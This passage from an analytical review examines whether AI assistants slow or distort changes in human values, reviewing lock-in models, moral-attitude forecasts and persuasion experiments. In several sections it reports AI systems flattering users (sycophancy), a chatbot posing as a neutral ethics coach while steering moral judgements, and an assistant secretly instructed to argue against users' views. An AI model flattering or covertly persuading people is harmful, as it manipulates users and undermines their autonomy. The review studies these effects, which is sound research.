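Here γ is how sensitive people are to a bad fit. Since the gap stays the same, people use the assistant as much as before. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", in which people keep relying on an assistant that fits them well while they and the assistant both fall behind changes in the world.

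The lag grows further if people also get information from the assistant. In an extension of the model, a share φ of what users learn about their circumstances is the assistant's picture of those circumstances. This strengthens the assistant's pull from α to α + φw and weakens the pull of experience from w to w(1 − φ). If φ is one half and α is 0.1, the formula gives a lag of 90 steps instead of 40.

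Institutions may slow down too. In another extension, the environment also responds to what people value, as when laws follow public opinion. If its responsiveness equals w, the steady speed of change is half of what outside pressures alone would produce when α is 0, and a third when α is 0.1. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". People's lag behind their institutions understates the slowdown, because the institutions have slowed as well. Measured in steps of the outside pressure, that lag grows only from 10 to about 13 as α rises from 0 to 0.1.

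### Shocks and flattery

In one set of simulations, the environment suddenly jumped by 0.8 units. Recovery time was the number of steps until average utility (a score that falls as values move away from the environment) returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer the more influence the assistants had, and was slowest when they had a strong influence (α above 0.25) but learned slowly (λ below 0.1).

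Tomašev and colleagues then compared two populations after a larger jump of 1.5 units. With α = 0.1, people were poorly matched to the new environment at first but soon recovered. With α = 0.5, they were still far from it when the run ended 120 steps later, and they were still using their assistants heavily. The researchers describe these people as trapped and call the result value lock-in.

The paper includes a proof that, in the basic model, the effects of a one-off shock always fade, so "trapped" is too strong a word for what the equations imply. With the default λ and w, and without noise or further drift, about 37% of the initial distance remains after 120 steps when α is 0.5, compared with about 6% when α is 0.1. The strongly influenced group would also get down to 6%, but only after some 350 steps. The lock-in in this model is slow recovery, which can still be serious because a second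 shock may arrive before people have recovered from the first.

The model represents sycophancy as a number s between 0 and 1 that makes a poor fit look better than it is. The chance of use becomes exp(−γ · (1 − s) · |V − M|²). With the default γ of 5 and a gap |V − M| of 0.4, use would be about 45% without sycophancy and 85% when s is 0.8. People who would otherwise have noticed that the assistant was out of date keep using it.

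Yet in these equations flattery has no effect on people's values. The assistant's pull is always α, even for someone who has stopped using it. Greater use matters only because an out-of-date assistant then carries out more of the person's tasks. The paper also gives a more general equation in which the pull depends on use, which seems more realistic. If the pull were 0.1 multiplied by the chance of use, flattery would increase the lag in the example above from about 29 steps to 37.

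### An assistant that pulls towards fixed values

In the basic model, the assistant has no values of its own. It pulls people towards values they used to hold because its picture of their values is outdated. If the world stopped changing, that picture would catch up and the pull would disappear. Many worries about AI are instead about an assistant that favours particular values whoever is using it.

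A small change to the equation illustrates the difference. Replace M with a fixed value A that never adapts to the user, and leave out friends and noise. People stop moving when the two pulls cancel:

α · (A − V) + w · (E − V) = 0, which gives V = (αA + wE) / (α + w)

With α = 0.1 and w = 0.05, V is two thirds of A plus one third of E. If the assistant's values are fixed, people settle two thirds of the way from E to the assistant's value, A, and stay there even if the world never changes again. An assistant that reflects people's past delays changes in their values but doesn't permanently displace them.

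Real assistants probably do some of both, since developers train them on general principles and let them adapt to each user. An appendix to the DeepMind paper models this case by giving the developer's values their own weight in the assistant's picture. If that weight equals λ, the assistant's effective pull towards the developer's values is half of α. People in the example would then settle halfway between the developer's values and those that suit their circumstances.

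A survey that reports only averages could miss this change. Suppose circumstances favour +1 on some value in one community and −1 in another, and a developer chooses 0 as a neutral compromise. With w = 0.05, an effective pull of 0.05 and no social contact between the communities, they settle at +0.5 and −0.5. The difference between them halves, but the average stays at 0. Contact between people can have the same effect without any AI, so a loss of diversity may not be due to assistants.

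### What the results depend on

E. Tomašev and colleagues assume that there is a set of values that suits people's circumstances, and that moving towards it is good for them. All the conclusions about harm depend on this assumption. It is plausible for a norm about reply times when everyone has changed jobs or moved abroad, but much less plausible if a government begins to reward informing on one's neighbours. In that case, people whose assistants kept them 40 steps behind would be better off than people who were 20 behind. The researchers acknowledge this and give the erosion of human rights protections as an example. The lag is calculated the same way in both cases, so the calculation can't be used to determine whether the lag is bad.

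The paper also proves that, under steady drift, people's losses always increase with α. This result follows from giving the assistant no way to help people learn, so it isn't a general finding about influential assistants. A good assistant might tell its user about new circumstances or explain what other people now expect. If an assistant with α = 0.1 also doubled w from 0.05 to 0.1, the lag would be 20 steps, the same as with no influence. Whether real assistants hold people back therefore depends on whether this help outweighs the lag their influence adds, and the model leaves out the help.

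Nobody has measured the parameters either, so the default values are choices. A time step also has no fixed length. If a step is a week, the additional lag of 20 steps is less than five months. If a step is a year, the lag is most of a generation, long enough for births and deaths to matter, and the model leaves them out. The experiments that the paper cites as evidence of AI influence mostly concern people moving towards a view that a chatbot promoted, which is closer to the fixed-value case than to a pull towards people's own past values.

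A developer could estimate λ today by changing a test user's stated values and measuring how long the assistant takes to reflect the change. Estimating α and w would take long studies of real users, and E may not be measurable at all. Even without measuring E, researchers could compare heavy users of personalised assistants with similar people who don't use one after a sudden change in circumstances, such as a new law or a pandemic. The heavy users should change their values later. If the two groups eventually reach the same values, that would support the basic model, whereas a lasting difference would fit the fixed-value version better.

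The model leaves out other kinds of value change. Its dimensions are fixed from the start, so no new value can appear, and a position on a dimension can't represent a change in what the value means. If "being there" for a friend slowly came to mean answering at once, V could stay the same. Tomašev and colleagues present the model as a low-effort way to find questions for richer simulations and say that simulations can't replace studies of real people. They propose an assistant that reduces its influence when the user needs to adapt, but this faces the same difficulty in practice, because the assistant would need some way to detect E.

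### A threshold, and some data

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a rival model in which change is more abrupt. People in a group each try to estimate an unknown quantity and consult the same AI system, which learns from their opinions and repeats the combined opinion back to them. They treat this as independent advice, although it partly consists of what they said earlier, so they count the same evidence twice.

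In this model, the system gives weight a to the opinion of each of its n users, and each user gives weight b to the system's opinion. The group eventually finds the truth if n · a · b is at most 1, but becomes certain of something false if it is greater than 1. Unlike a shock in the DeepMind model, this error never fades.

If there is a threshold, a small trial could fail to reveal what would happen in a larger group. Suppose a and b are both 0.12. In a trial with 50 users, n · a · b is 0.72, and the group doesn't lock in a false belief. With 100 users it is 1.44, and the group does. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so adding users doesn't necessarily increase the danger. Their proof also concerns questions that have a true answer, and how far it applies to values is an open question.

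Qiu and colleagues' work stands out because they looked for signs of the loop in real use. They analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year, and measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in the users' messages. They reasoned that, if the loop exists, this variety should start to fall faster whenever a new version trained on more recent human data replaces an old one.

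On their main measure, the trend did turn downwards at all three version changes they could examine. The rest of the evidence was mixed. Over the whole period, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo, which the hypothesis doesn't explain. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed towards a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

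Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. For example, a new version of the chatbot may be better at some tasks than others, which could change what people use it for. The data also record only the subjects people raised with a chatbot, so someone who stops asking it about religion may be as devout as before.

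## How accurate have forecasts of changing moral attitudes been?

The formal models depend on numbers that nobody has measured, and the written scenarios have no track record. Survey forecasts are easier to check. For example, a 2021 prediction that 69% of Americans will accept same-sex relations in 2024 can be compared with the 2024 survey. Researchers have tested forecasts by social scientists, forecasts based on the arguments people use, and forecasts by language models. None of these tests covered attitudes that AI had changed, but they indicate how well forecasters do when they have years of data on a familiar question, which is an easier task than the one facing a developer of AI companions.

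### Social scientists against simple statistics

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, ran two tournaments during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Teams of scientists received monthly US figures for 12 measures, starting in January 2017. Six covered bias towards African Americans, bias towards Asian Americans, and bias about women and careers, each measured both by direct questions and by a test of automatic associations. The others were support for each of the two main parties, political polarisation, life satisfaction, and positive and negative emotion on Twitter. In May 2020, 86 teams forecast the next twelve months for whichever measures they chose. In November, 120 teams, some of them returning, forecast the next six months.

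A team's score was its average error divided by the average month-to-month change in the earlier data, so lower scores were better. If a measure had moved by an average of one point a month and a team was off by an average of three points, the team scored 3. The organisers compared the teams with three simple methods: the past average, a random walk and a straight line through past figures. In the first tournament they also collected forecasts from 802 members of the public.

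On average, the scientists did no better than the simple methods or the public. They beat all three simple methods on only one measure in the first tournament, stated bias about women and careers, and on five in the second. Beating all three is a demanding standard, since nobody knows beforehand which will do best, but even against the average of the three the scientists' advantage was small.

The results on individual measures are more encouraging than the overall result. In the second tournament, the scientists won on five measures, all about racial or gender bias, which come closer to moral attitudes than party support or the mood of tweets. They did worst against the simple methods on polarisation, where a straight-line forecast was clearly more accurate. However, they were forecasting only six months ahead and had nearly four years of monthly data, which nobody has for questions such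 as whether it is rude to answer a friend the next day.

The pandemic made forecasting harder. The data for the first tournament ended in March 2020, and many measures then jumped before drifting back. The teams' average error was therefore larger for the first six months (3.16) than for the following six (2.59), although forecasts usually get worse further into the future. Among teams that forecast the same winter in both tournaments, the average error for that winter fell from 2.54 to 1.99 once they had seen the pandemic's first months.

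The organisers accept that social scientists might do better in normal times. But forecasting what AI will do to values means forecasting the effects of a disruption, so a disrupted year may be the fairer test. It is also discouraging that the forecasts improved because of data from after the shock, since the equivalent for an AI product would be data from after its release.

Teams were more accurate if they had a member who had published on the topic or entered a forecasting tournament before, drew on several disciplines, used past data, and kept their statistical model simple. Their confidence made no difference. Most of these advantages were slight, and everything the organisers recorded about teams and their methods explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy. Around 40% of the forecasts used theory or intuition alone. In the first tournament, these were no more accurate than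 the public's forecasts, while forecasts that used data were more accurate than the public's (d = 0.39). This result is a warning for writers of techno-moral scenarios, who rely on the same sort of theory and intuition when they decide how a controversy will end.

*Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023) describes a study in which several hundred psychologists made quick predictions early in the pandemic about how trust, individualism, traditionalism and other features of American life would change over periods of up to two years. The psychologists were no more accurate than laypeople, though they were less confident.

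### Predicting opinion from arguments

In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) started from the theory that liberals and conservatives both respond to arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty, while arguments about authority or purity persuade mainly conservatives. An opinion that is easy to defend by appealing to harm or fairness can therefore win supporters on both sides, and should become more popular over time. The researchers call this an argument advantage.

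To measure argument advantage, researchers ask people a yes-or-no question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. From a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly", participants tick the ones that justify their own answer. They also tick the ones they would expect the other side to use. For each widely accepted argument, the researchers take the share of participants who linked it to "yes" and subtract the share who linked it to "no". The argument advantage is the average of these differences and lies between −1 and 1. People on opposite sides of an issue produce nearly the same score, so the measure doesn't simply reflect which side is more popular.

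The forecast for the share *y* of people who hold an opinion is

logit(y later) = logit(y now) + (α + β · argument advantage) · years

Here logit(y) is log(y / (1 − y)), which keeps the forecast between 0% and 100%. α and β come from past trends across all the issues, and were 0.00 and 0.24 for the forecasts from 2018. Past trends therefore set only the general speed of change, and the arguments determine its direction. The trend method replaces the bracketed term with the issue's own past trend, and "no change" replaces it with zero.

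Strimling and colleagues published predictions for 102 issues before the results of the next General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972. The pandemic delayed that survey until 2021, and it covered only 60 of the 102 issues. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points. The first four rows are based on what each method would have predicted for 63 issues, and only the last row is based on a real forecast.

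| Period | Argument method | Past trend | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2018 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 2012 to 2018 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 2014 to 2018 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| 2016 to 2018 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 2018 to 2021 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.7 |

The researchers had said in advance that they would count the method a success if it beat a forecast of "no change", and it did, by about a quarter of a percentage point. It tied with the trend method on the size of the errors but predicted the direction of change correctly more often, 68% of the time against 60%.

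The argument method predicted the direction of change correctly on 41 of the 60 issues, only five more than the other method. Even in the most favourable case, where the methods disagreed on only five issues and the argument method was right on all of them, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided, in favour of either method, about 6% of the time. The 60 issues also overlap a good deal, since the researchers sorted them into just 21 themes, so they amount to fewer than 60 independent tests.

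The gap between the argument and trend methods widened when Strimling and colleagues left out 14 issues connected with the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol. On the remaining 46, the argument method predicted the right direction for 76% and the trend method for 61%, and the argument method's errors were now clearly smaller too. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and in 2018 nobody could have known which issues to drop. Leaving them out is reasonable for testing a theory about slow, steady pressure, but it overstates how much anyone could have relied on the forecasts beforehand. The largest errors were on whether to allow a speech by someone who wants the military to take over the government, where the argument method was off by nearly 13 points, slightly more than a forecast of no change.

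The survey method had also changed. Interviewers had previously visited people at home, but in 2021 most of the survey moved online and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. Some of the apparent change in opinion will be due to a change in who answered.

The reconstructions favor the theory more over longer periods, as the theory predicts. But most of the argument ratings come from work published in 2021, so a forecaster in 2010 would not have had them. Similarly, *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and opinion trends on 35 policies, which is a close fit to past data but not a forecast. Strimling and colleagues expected their predictions to be detectably better than the trend method's from 2022 onwards. Their predictions run to 2030, and anyone can now check them against the 2022 and 2024 surveys.

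The researchers also warn that the method is meant for moral questions and doesn't suit opinions on technology. The norm about reply times falls between the two, because it concerns what friends owe each other but a technology would unsettle it.

### Language models as forecasters

Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, had language models predict answers to the same survey, partly in the hope that such forecasts could one day inform what AI systems are aligned to. In the main retrospective test, an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model started from 2010 and predicted the 2024 answers to 16 questions. Its predictions were off by 6.4 points on average, compared with 9.2 for repeating the 2010 figures.

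Ghenis reports that the model predicted the direction of change correctly in 15 of 16 cases (94%), but the paper's own table marks two misses, which makes it 14 of 16 (88%). Each case measures the share of people giving the more liberal answer. That share rose in 13 of the 16 cases, so predicting a rise every time would have been almost as accurate.

The model may also have seen many of the results it was asked to forecast, because its training data ran to September 2021, after most of the forecast period. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't fix this. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still did much better on questions whose answers they could have seen in training, and the instruction closed only about half of the gap. Asking for written reasoning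 didn't solve the problem either. The reasoning usually contained no facts from 2023 or later, but the forecasts were still accurate enough to suggest that the models were using them.

Hindsight can also bias the choice of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that people who test a model on past events already know what happened when they pick the questions. All 16 of Ghenis's questions had shown some change over the years, as Ghenis acknowledges, which puts a forecast of "no change" at a disadvantage.

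A cleaner test used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey. The prompt set the date as 2021 and listed the share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations in various years, including 11% in 1973, 42% in 2010, 57% in 2018 and 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% range of 66% to 72%. The actual share was 54.7%. A forecast of no change from 2021 would have been off by about 7 points, half the model's error.

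Strimling and colleagues' formula also extends trends, so this failure is not specific to language models. The formula assumes a constant drift, so it would have forecast that the rise in this area, which it predicted correctly up to 2021, would continue to 2024. GPT-4o's prompt also left out the 2022 figure of 61%, which was public before the model's training ended and suggested that the rise had stalled.

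Acceptance fell by 7 points between 2021 and 2024, but the 2024 figure was about 2 points below that of 2018, the last survey with ordinary face-to-face interviews. Part of the reversal may be an artefact, because people may answer sensitive questions more candidly on a website than to an interviewer, and the unusual sample of 2021 may have made that year's figure too high. However, the fall since 2021 appeared among Democrats, independents and Republicans and in every age group, and Gallup's separate polling also showed some softening. Ghenis makes no adjustment for the change of method, because the survey's organisers have published no official way to convert between the old and new figures. The model's forecast of 69% was far off whatever the true size of the drop.

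The paper gives two figures for the models' overall advantage. According to its introduction, they beat time-series methods, such as extending a straight line, by a factor of 2.2. In the results, they beat "no change" by a factor of 1.44, which agrees with the table (9.2 divided by 6.4). These are different comparisons, so both figures could be true. But if they came from the same test, the time-series methods' errors must have been about one and a half times as large as those of "no change", and beating them would not be much of an achievement. The smaller figure is the one to use, with the reservation about leaked data.

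The models' uncertainty ranges were also too narrow. GPT-4o gave 80% ranges for 17 questions in the 2024 survey, but only 59% of the results fell inside them. It forecasts 66% acceptance of same-sex relations in 2030. Even after Ghenis widened the range for that forecast, the lower end is above the 2024 result.

### Newer models

In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) used language models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to predict answers to the World Values Survey in China and the United States. They divided people into 51 groups by sex, age, education and income, and took each group's most common answer to each question. The models received a group's answer from around 2011 or 2012, plus an assessment of how major events since then might have affected it, and had to predict the group's answer for 2017 or 2018.

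The best version for American groups scored 80%, against 54% for the same model when it had only the group's description. Much of this gain could come from copying the group's earlier answer rather than modelling change, because a group's most common answer often stays the same from one survey to the next. The main comparisons include no "same as last time" baseline to check this. The surveys are also older than the models, so the results may have been in the training data.

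Forecasts may not improve quickly as models get bigger. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) had models predict how individual Americans would answer a 2019 survey, given their answers in earlier rounds going back to 1986. More computing power improved the predictions, but accuracy rose more slowly than it did when models only had to reproduce the opinions a group held at one time. The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters, so any estimate of how the leading systems would do relies partly on extrapolation.

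On ordinary forecasting questions, AI has caught up with very good human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found the two statistically indistinguishable in July. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance. The bots had been about 20 points behind in the spring of 2025. GPT-4o's miss is therefore poor evidence of what a forecasting system could do today. However, none of these tests involved a current model predicting moral attitudes in a survey that hadn't happened yet.

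Attributing a shift to AI requires conditional forecasts, such as how many people will call a day's silence rude if AI companions spread, and how many will if they don't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts still thought them behind the top human forecasters. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead about causes, because companions might spread fastest where people already feel neglected. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing causal forecasts in a strategy game, where, unlike in a society, they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

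### Forecasting the technology first

Forecasting how AI will change values also requires forecasting AI progress, and most forecasts of that progress have been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

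Some forecasts were far off. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

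AI's effect on values probably depends more on how many people use it, and for what, than on what it can prove. Forecasts of use and economic effects have been closer. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd says they were right. So the record doesn't support doubling every forecast. Todd's prediction for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high.

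An error in forecasting how many people will use AI still causes an error in forecasting values. Suppose a forecaster knew that every 10-point rise in the share of adults with an AI companion makes another 2% of adults think slow replies are rude. If they expected use to rise by 10 points and it rose by 40, they would predict a shift of 2 points and see one of 8, despite being right about how use affects attitudes. Publishing the forecast of use separately from the forecast of its effect on attitudes would help people tell later which one had failed.

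### A shift with no past trend

Most of the forecasts in these tests began with a series of past answers. No such series exists for a norm about reply times in the age of AI companions, so forecasters can't project a trend. Even a forecast of "no change" requires at least one survey. That leaves theory and intuition, and in the Forecasting Collaborative's first tournament, scientists who relied on those alone did no better than the public.

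The argument method is the most promising exception, because Strimling and colleagues designed it to work for issues without historical data. In an invented example, 40% of adults in 2026 think a friend who takes a day to answer a distressed message has done something wrong. For simplicity, the example uses only three widely accepted arguments. Sixty per cent of participants link harm to the view that the friend did wrong and 10% link it to the opposite view, a difference of 0.50. For fairness the figures are 35% and 25%, a difference of 0.10. For liberty they are 5% and 35%, a difference of −0.30, since people may feel that friends should be free to put their phones away. The average of the three differences is 0.10.

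With α at 0.00 and β at 0.24, the yearly drift is 0.024, and the share would rise from 40% to about 43.5% by 2032. That rise of about 3.5 points is smaller than the method's typical error in 2021, which was 5.4 points after only three years. The forecast would therefore be some guide to the direction of change but very little guide to its size. The method would predict a ten-point rise by 2032 only if the argument advantage were about 0.28.

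This calculation relies on two untested assumptions. It uses a value of β estimated from long-running American disputes, such as those over abortion and the death penalty, but a norm unsettled by a new product might change much faster. It also treats the argument advantage as fixed, although AI companions could change it. If people reinterpret friendship so that a slow reply counts as neglect, more of them will link slow replies to harm, and a rating from 2026 would not reflect that change. All but five of the 102 issues in the original forecast had enough past data to estimate a trend, so the method's success rate is weak evidence of how well it would work on new issues. A fair test would rate a few dozen AI-related norms now, publish the predicted directions and check them in 2030.

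In the meantime, someone could start the survey series. With 1,500 people in each round, two rounds must differ by about 3.5 points before the change is clearly larger than sampling error. A norm moving as slowly as the one in the example would take six years to change that much, while one moving ten points in six years would take about two.

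## What have experiments shown about AI changing people's moral views?

Experimenters can create their own comparison instead of relying on a series of past answers, as forecasters must. They give some people one AI system and others a different one or none, then ask everyone the same questions. If people were assigned at random, the experimenters can attribute the difference between the groups' answers to the AI.

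Discussions of these experiments often mix up three claims. The first is that AI can change people's views when someone instructs it to, and the evidence for this is strong. The second is that ordinary assistants change people's views without anyone intending it. There is moderate evidence that they change preferences and expectations, but very little about moral values. The third is that AI is changing the norms of whole communities, which hardly any experiment has tested.

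### The Hong Kong experiment

The most relevant experiment is in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong. The 53 participants, whose average age was 23, each completed eight rounds. In each round, they read about a moderately immoral event, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9. They then talked for five minutes with a chatbot that posed as a neutral ethics coach, and rated the same event again.

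In four of the rounds, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to raise the rating if it had started below 5 and lower it if it had started above 5. In the other four, it discussed something harmless, such as whether dogs are better than cats. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the events again.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
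| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (the same 26) | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Harmless chat (the same 26) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (all 47) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |

The shifts in both directions were statistically significant. The final ratings did not differ significantly from those made straight after the chat, so the abstract's claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks is doubtful. The shift towards strictness had a Cohen's d (the shift divided by the spread of individual ratings) of about 0.95 on both occasions. The researchers planned their sample size assuming a large effect, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it.

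A more serious problem is regression to the mean. People's ratings vary a little from day to day, so someone who gives an unusually high rating will probably give a lower one next time, even if nobody tries to persuade them. In this study the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, which is also the direction they would drift on their own.

The harmless chats in the table can't rule out regression to the mean, because high ratings drifting down could cancel out low ratings drifting up. In a supplementary analysis, Teng and colleagues split these control ratings by starting point. Neither the high nor the low ones moved significantly over the five-minute chat, while the ratings that the chatbot had argued about did. Regression to the mean is therefore unlikely to explain the immediate effect. But simply discussing the case might explain part of it, since people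 who had done so had more reason to reconsider their rating than people who had discussed pets. A chatbot that discussed the case without taking a side would have been a better comparison.

The supplementary analysis gives much weaker support for the two-week result. By then, control ratings that had started above 5 had fallen significantly (p = 0.005), and those that had started below 5 had risen slightly. The ratings the chatbot had influenced stayed roughly where it had left them. The researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted. But the high control ratings were moving in the direction the chatbot had pushed, so the gap between persuaded and unpersuaded people was shrinking. The chatbot may partly have brought forward a change that would have happened anyway. Testing this would require comparing the whole change from the first rating to the last with the change in control ratings that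 had started equally high or low, which the paper does not do.

The study's overall persuasion score has a related flaw. In the rounds with persuasion, any movement in the chatbot's direction counts as positive, while in the control rounds, every rise counts as positive and every fall as negative. If someone's ratings drifted from 8 to 7 and from 3 to 4 without any persuasion, the two methods would score that drift differently. Scored as a persuasion round in which the chatbot had argued for both changes, it would average (1/8 + 1/3) / 2, or 0.23. Scored as a control round, it would average (−1/8 + 1/3) / 2, or 0.10. The actual scores after two weeks were 0.16 with persuasion and 0.03 without, which is about the same difference as in this example.

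Participants might also have guessed what the researchers wanted and acted accordingly, but this is probably a smaller problem. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) cites evidence that results barely change even when researchers tell participants the purpose of an experiment. The claim that participants didn't notice the persuasion is less certain, because Teng and colleagues inferred it from people finding both chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

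The Hong Kong study is therefore reasonable evidence that a chatbot can move moral ratings within minutes, but weak evidence that the change lasts. It can't show whether a chatbot could make people who already judge harshly even harsher, because the researchers almost never tested this. If they had chosen the direction of persuasion at random, they would have tested it and largely removed the problem of regression to the mean.

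### Persuasion on instruction

Larger experiments on other subjects leave little doubt that AI can persuade people. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that personalised conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations for such conversations across nine trials. A standard deviation measures the spread of individual scores, so this is roughly a Cohen's d of 0.45.

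*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest tests, in which 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than one point.

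AI can also influence people without openly arguing with them. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. They were twice as likely as the others to write a paragraph supporting that side, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they agreed with it (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*).

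Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in March 2026 with experiments on about 2,500 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, which are closer to moral questions than social media is. People who saw biased suggestions moved about half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale. They moved even if they didn't accept the suggested text, as Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* notes. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which analysed 1,291 writing sessions, suggests this happens because writers with an opinionated assistant stop searching their own memories for ideas and instead evaluate and elaborate on the assistant's. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured attitudes straight after the writing task,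 so the experiments can't show how long the change lasted.

Warnings about bias did not help in the autocomplete experiments, but they may work better in conversations. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that warnings before a chat gave people some protection. Perhaps people can discount an argument when they recognise it as one, but a suggested half-sentence contains little for them to dispute.

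In all these experiments, the researchers chose what people would discuss or write about. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people choose for themselves. They built a general-purpose assistant, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

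Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Seven weekly surveys during the trial found no detectable effect.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had had a conversation in which it mentioned the subject. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered basic income. If the persuasion had no effect on those 40%, its average effect on the rest was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.057. That is only about a sixth of the effect of one open conversation, so lack of opportunity can't fully explain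 the small average effect. The chatbot's instructions also allowed it to bring up basic income only once in a relevant session.

This is reassuring about covert political campaigns, but it may not carry over to moral advice, because few people bring up basic income with a chatbot, while many ask about their own conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of American adults under 30 have sought relationship advice from AI. If a chatbot's advice reflected a hidden view of what friends owe each other, users could encounter that view just by asking about their own conflicts.

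### From a judgement to a value

Even a lasting change in a moral judgement wouldn't show that a value had changed, because a judgement also depends on what a person believes about the case. Suppose Ana first rates the manager who promoted a relative at 8. The Hong Kong chatbot was instructed to mention mitigating factors, such as pressure on the person or missing information, so it asks whether the manager had any other candidates. Ana now thinks there may have been nobody else and lowers her rating to 7, though she cares about fairness as much as before. She might have given the same rating because she had come to think that loyalty to family matters more than fairness, which would be a change in how she ranks her values.

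Researchers could tell whether a chatbot changed someone's values or only their view of one case by asking about cases the chatbot never mentioned. Ana should also become more tolerant of a teacher who gives a friend's child better marks if she now cares less about fairness, but not if she has only changed her mind about the manager. Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight events each time, so they claim more in their title than their experiment could show.

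Their questions about punishment partly test whether people had changed how much they cared about a wrong, since one might then expect them to want a different punishment too. The punishments people wanted didn't change significantly when the chatbot argued for leniency. When it argued for strictness, punishment ratings rose from 3.23 to 4.25 over the two weeks, but the increase was not significant straight after the chat. The researchers say that punishment is a separate kind of response and that their chatbot did not target it. This fairly defends the result on immorality, but it also makes it harder to say that foundational values moved.

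The political experiments suggest that AI persuades people mostly by changing what they believe about the facts. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies and found that providing a lot of facts and evidence worked best. Recasting the issue in moral terms worked worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. Some of the facts were wrong, since the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Someone who changes their view of a policy because of a false statistic may change it back after learning the truth, which would be unlikely if their values had changed.

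Changed judgements could still change people's values over time. On the Deweyan account, people form values partly from experience with particular cases, so someone who repeatedly excuses favouritism may eventually care less about fairness. The chatbot experiments have not tracked moral judgements long enough to test this.

### Ordinary assistants

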